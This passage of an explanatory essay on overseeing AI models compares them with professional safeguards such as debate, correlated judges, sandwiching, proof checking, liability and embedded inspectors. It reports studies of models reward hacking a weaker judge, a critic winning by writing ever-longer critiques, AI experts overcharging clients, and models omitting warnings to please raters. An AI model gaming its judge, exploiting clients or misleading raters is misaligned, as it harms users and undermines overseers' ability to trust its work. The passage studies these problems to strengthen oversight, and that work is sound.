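Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding fits what happens to patients, who benefit from a second opinion if the second doctor knows something useful and they follow it up. The experiment also suggests that debates can be short, because a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

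### Training against a critic

These experiments used finished models, so they don't show what happens when training rewards a model for errors its judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge that set the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

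When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up longer during training with debate. This matters more in practice, because a company that doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

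The critic also needed supervision. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, though that sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its objections. A patient also risks being swayed by lengthy criticism from a second doctor who is paid to find fault with the first.

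### When both opinions share a mistake

Requiring two Zurich dentists to agree would have cut the risk of an unnecessary filling from 28% to 8%, because dentists chosen at random make largely independent mistakes. AI models don't. Write p for each checker's chance of a mistake and ρ for the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

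Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. At that correlation, two checkers that are each wrong 28% of the time would both be wrong 12% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of around 0.7 among copies of the same MiniMax model. At 0.7, both checkers would be wrong 22% of the time, so a second check by the same model adds little.

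Adding more judges doesn't help much. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Using models from different families has limited benefit because their mistakes still overlap. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If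 this continues, AI second opinions will become less useful as people come to depend on them.

A company can at least find out which mistakes its judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking this with a small set of questions that have trusted answers, before relying on the judges' agreement on other questions. For the drug question, pharmacists would have to supply those answers.

### Checking the method against specialists

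An audit study tests an expert on a case with a known answer. *Sandwiching* tests a method of oversight in a similar way. The name comes from choosing a task at which the model is better than laypeople but worse than specialists:

1. Laypeople use the method, such as questioning the model or reading a debate, to get the best answers they can. Specialists may not help them.
2. The laypeople stop when they are satisfied with the answers.
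3. Specialists judge how well they did.

If the laypeople come close to the specialists' standard, there is some reason to trust the method where no specialist is available. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of this test in 2022. They gave people difficult exam questions, and questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. The method was simply to talk with a model that often made mistakes, and the researchers checked people's answers against published ones instead of asking specialists.

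| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which seems to show that laypeople can catch a more knowledgeable model's mistakes. But the results for each task came from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant for doing too well without help. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after every question.

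In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the success: people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. On the exam questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse.

A rough calculation supports this. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, as people did alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If she copies its answers instead of guessing, and it does equally well on the questions she doesn't know, her score rises to 76%. People scored almost exactly that with the model, so they could have done so without catching any of its mistakes. On the story questions, the same strategy would give 72%, less than the 77% people achieved. They may have checked the model's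 answers there, because they could ask for a quotation and look for it in the text.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, and made sure the model's answer was right 75% of the time. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Seeing arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

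These results are disappointing for conversation as a safeguard, but they show the value of sandwiching, which exposed the weakness before anybody relied on conversation. Sandwiching works wherever specialists still know better than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design for people who order software in everyday language and can't check the code, because experienced programmers can still judge the result. A pharmacist can also judge the answer about Paxlovid. In mathematics, though, AI has now produced a proof too long for any specialist to read.

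### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines long, so a mathematician who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish it.

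The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, the basic assumptions of mathematics and what the proof has already established. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the outside mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed the proof, along with a later version of 76,000 lines. The people who ran these checks didn't need to trust Claude or be as good at mathematics as it is.

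Having a computer check a proof written in Lean is the best existing way to judge a more knowledgeable expert. The computer can confirm that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and many mathematicians understand it.

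A valid proof of the wrong statement can be useless. Suppose a model proves that no two medicines on a patient's list appear together in a table of dangerous combinations. If Paxlovid is on the list but the table uses the name of one of its ingredients, ritonavir, the proof could be correct even though the patient is in danger. Similarly, watching a mechanic fit a new engine doesn't protect a car owner who didn't need one.

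This safeguard works for few tasks, because most have no exact definition of success. A programmer can prove that a program puts a list in alphabetical order, but writing down what would make a hospital's software safe and convenient for nurses is much harder. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair settlement for a broken leg. For such work, people have to rely on evidence and judgment, which an expert can influence.

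### What a penalty could mean for a model

A doctor who harms a patient can be sued or lose their license, but a model has no money or license to lose. The law can penalize the company behind the model, which gives the company a reason to correct faults that injured people can prove. In training, the closest equivalent to liability is a negative reward when an answer turns out to be wrong.

The size of the penalty depends on how often people discover the error. Suppose that leaving out a warning earns a model g extra points from raters, and that somebody later discovers the omission with probability d. The penalty L outweighs the gain only if

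L > g / d

If people discover one omission in 20, the penalty for a discovered omission has to be more than 20 times the gain from omitting to deter it. If they never discover omissions, no penalty is large enough. Very large penalties could also lead a model to warn about everything, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests.

Experiments with AI experts have used a stronger liability rule. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the expert in the same kind of market as the 2011 experiment, with human clients, and instructed it to maximize its own payoff. Under liability, the expert could not leave a problem unsolved. The table shows the total income of experts and clients as a share of the most they could have earned.

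| Safeguard | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% |

Liability brought markets with AI experts level with those with human experts, while verifiability barely helped either. Even under liability, a group of four clients earned less in total with AI experts (7.6) than with human ones (10.1), because the AI experts always charged for the large service and set a high price for it.

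Disclosure worked surprisingly well in another part of the same experiment, where human experts could delegate their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When clients could see the goal, the share who went to a model instructed to maximize the combined payoff of expert and client rose from 20% to 58%, and total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum, without any liability rule. But the experiment guaranteed that the disclosure was true. Users of a commercial model can read what goal the company intended, but they can't check whether training produced a model that pursues it, and the company may not know either.

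Reputation was an unreliable safeguard in markets where AI models played both clients and experts. Erlei and Meub compared markets in which clients could recognize individual experts with markets in which they couldn't. Recognition cut clients' earnings from $160 to $55 when experts were self-interested, but raised them from $103 to $184 when experts had no stated goal.

Even the success of liability is hard to carry over, because the computer running the experiment had a record of which problems were major. A company that knew which of its model's answers left out an essential warning wouldn't need a liability rule, because it could correct those answers.

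### Inspectors inside the companies

A lay rater sees two answers, but an inspector with access to a company can look at thousands, compare versions of the model and read its training records. She could check, for example, whether warnings about drugs became rarer after training on human ratings. Peer reviewers have a similar advantage over clients because they see the whole file.

Two leading AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and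 Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are only weeks old and depend on the companies' consent. Illinois has gone further by becoming the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

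Inspectors are best placed to find failures that show up only across many clients, and to catch a company that ignores its own rules. They can notice that a model warns pharmacists but not patients, but they need a pharmacist to tell them whether the warning matters. They may also be able to confirm that a company followed its procedures but not whether its model's advice is right.

The remaining professional safeguards have looser counterparts:

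| Professional safeguard | Nearest AI method | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition | Choosing between rival models | Users who can compare quality as well as price |
| Separating diagnosis from treatment | One model decides what is needed and another does the work | A first model with different blind spots |
| Better-informed clients | Answers that cite sources the user can read | Users with the time and knowledge to follow them |
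| Licensing | Exams that a model must pass before release | Exams that predict how well it serves real users |

### What if nobody is the model's equal?

Professions can supervise themselves because one surgeon can judge another. Half the safeguards that protect clients need a second expert of equal ability, and a successful lawsuit often does too. If a model knows more than every human specialist, no human can give a second opinion on its work, and sandwiching is impossible because it needs experts who know more than the model. This is a serious objection to using the professions as a guide, and the main one. Human institutions that supervise experts seem to rely on a trusted expert, on someone who can follow the expert's explanation, or on results that people can observe. It is hard to think of one that works well without any of these.

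The most familiar way to judge someone who knows more than you is by their results. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, compares overseeing models that know more than their raters to science, which keeps establishing truths that nobody knew before. People can test an idea by experiment without being as clever as the person who had it.

Hubinger doubts that peer review deserves much credit for scientific progress, because researchers in whole fields have learned to please reviewers by trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. Hubinger gives more credit to scientists who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find. If that's right, the professions depend less on equal peers than the objection assumes. But this doesn't help AI oversight much, because it makes the expert's good faith more important, and we can't take good faith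 for granted in a model trained on approval.

Hubinger also likes markets, because investors reward a good idea before anyone has seen the results. In the AI version, one model learns to forecast results, and another earns reward for ideas that change the forecasts. Someone must eventually check the forecasts against real results, but some results can't be observed. For example, no experiment will show what an accident victim would have received if she had refused to settle.

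Another reply is to break the work into pieces small enough for people to judge. This suits the drug question well, because Paxlovid contains two drugs, so adding verapamil makes three pairs, which a careful layperson could look up. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on using AI to automate AI safety research, doubts that decomposition or debate would help much on the hardest tasks. Carlsmith's example is a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Dividing the work wouldn't give them the understanding they lack, and human string theorists might be just as helpless with the work of a superhuman model.

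Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, partly because the immediate goal is more modest. A model as good as the best human researchers could do an enormous amount of safety work, and by definition it would have human peers. People could start with the work they can check best, using experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and then use the results to develop better ways of checking the rest. Carlsmith worries most about research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, such as philosophy or overall plans for AI safety, because people have a poor record of settling such questions.

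This plan works only if the checkable work improves oversight before models surpass human judgment in subjects that experiments and proofs can't settle. Mathematics is encouraging because computers could already check proofs when AI began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer. Medicine has clinical trials, but they take years, and the law has nothing similar.

Other AI models could also serve as the missing peers. They need to be capable enough to find the errors and independent enough not to share them, and these requirements conflict if capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Using weaker models avoids some of the shared mistakes but widens the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues with four kinds of oversight game. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen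 model grew stronger.

The most promising reply is that researchers can test a model in ways that no profession could test its members. They can repeat a case as often as they like without the model retaining anything from earlier attempts, change one word in a patient's question, or plant an error in a colleague's work. A hospital that could test its surgeons this way would depend much less on their opinions of each other.

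Repeated trials have limits too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that such experiments often instruct a model to argue truthfully or untruthfully, and so assume that it can imitate a misbehaving model reasonably well. Researchers can also experiment only on existing models, and a method that works on them may fail on a much more capable successor. Every trial also needs a known right answer, so it measures the model's behavior only where people can already check it.

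The central uncertainty is whether that behavior carries over to questions people can't check. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A student who can't check a string theory textbook may reasonably trust it because professors wrote it. We often have good reason to believe that human researchers are trying to do honest work. We have less evidence of this kind about AI models, but experiments can supply some. A company could have pharmacists rate its model's answers about heart drugs and lay raters rate everything else, and then have specialists check its answers about antibiotics. If the model had learned to give necessary warnings about antibiotics too, the company would have some reason to trust its answers about drugs that no pharmacist had checked. If it gave them only for heart drugs, the company couldn't use its good record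 on those to judge its other answers.
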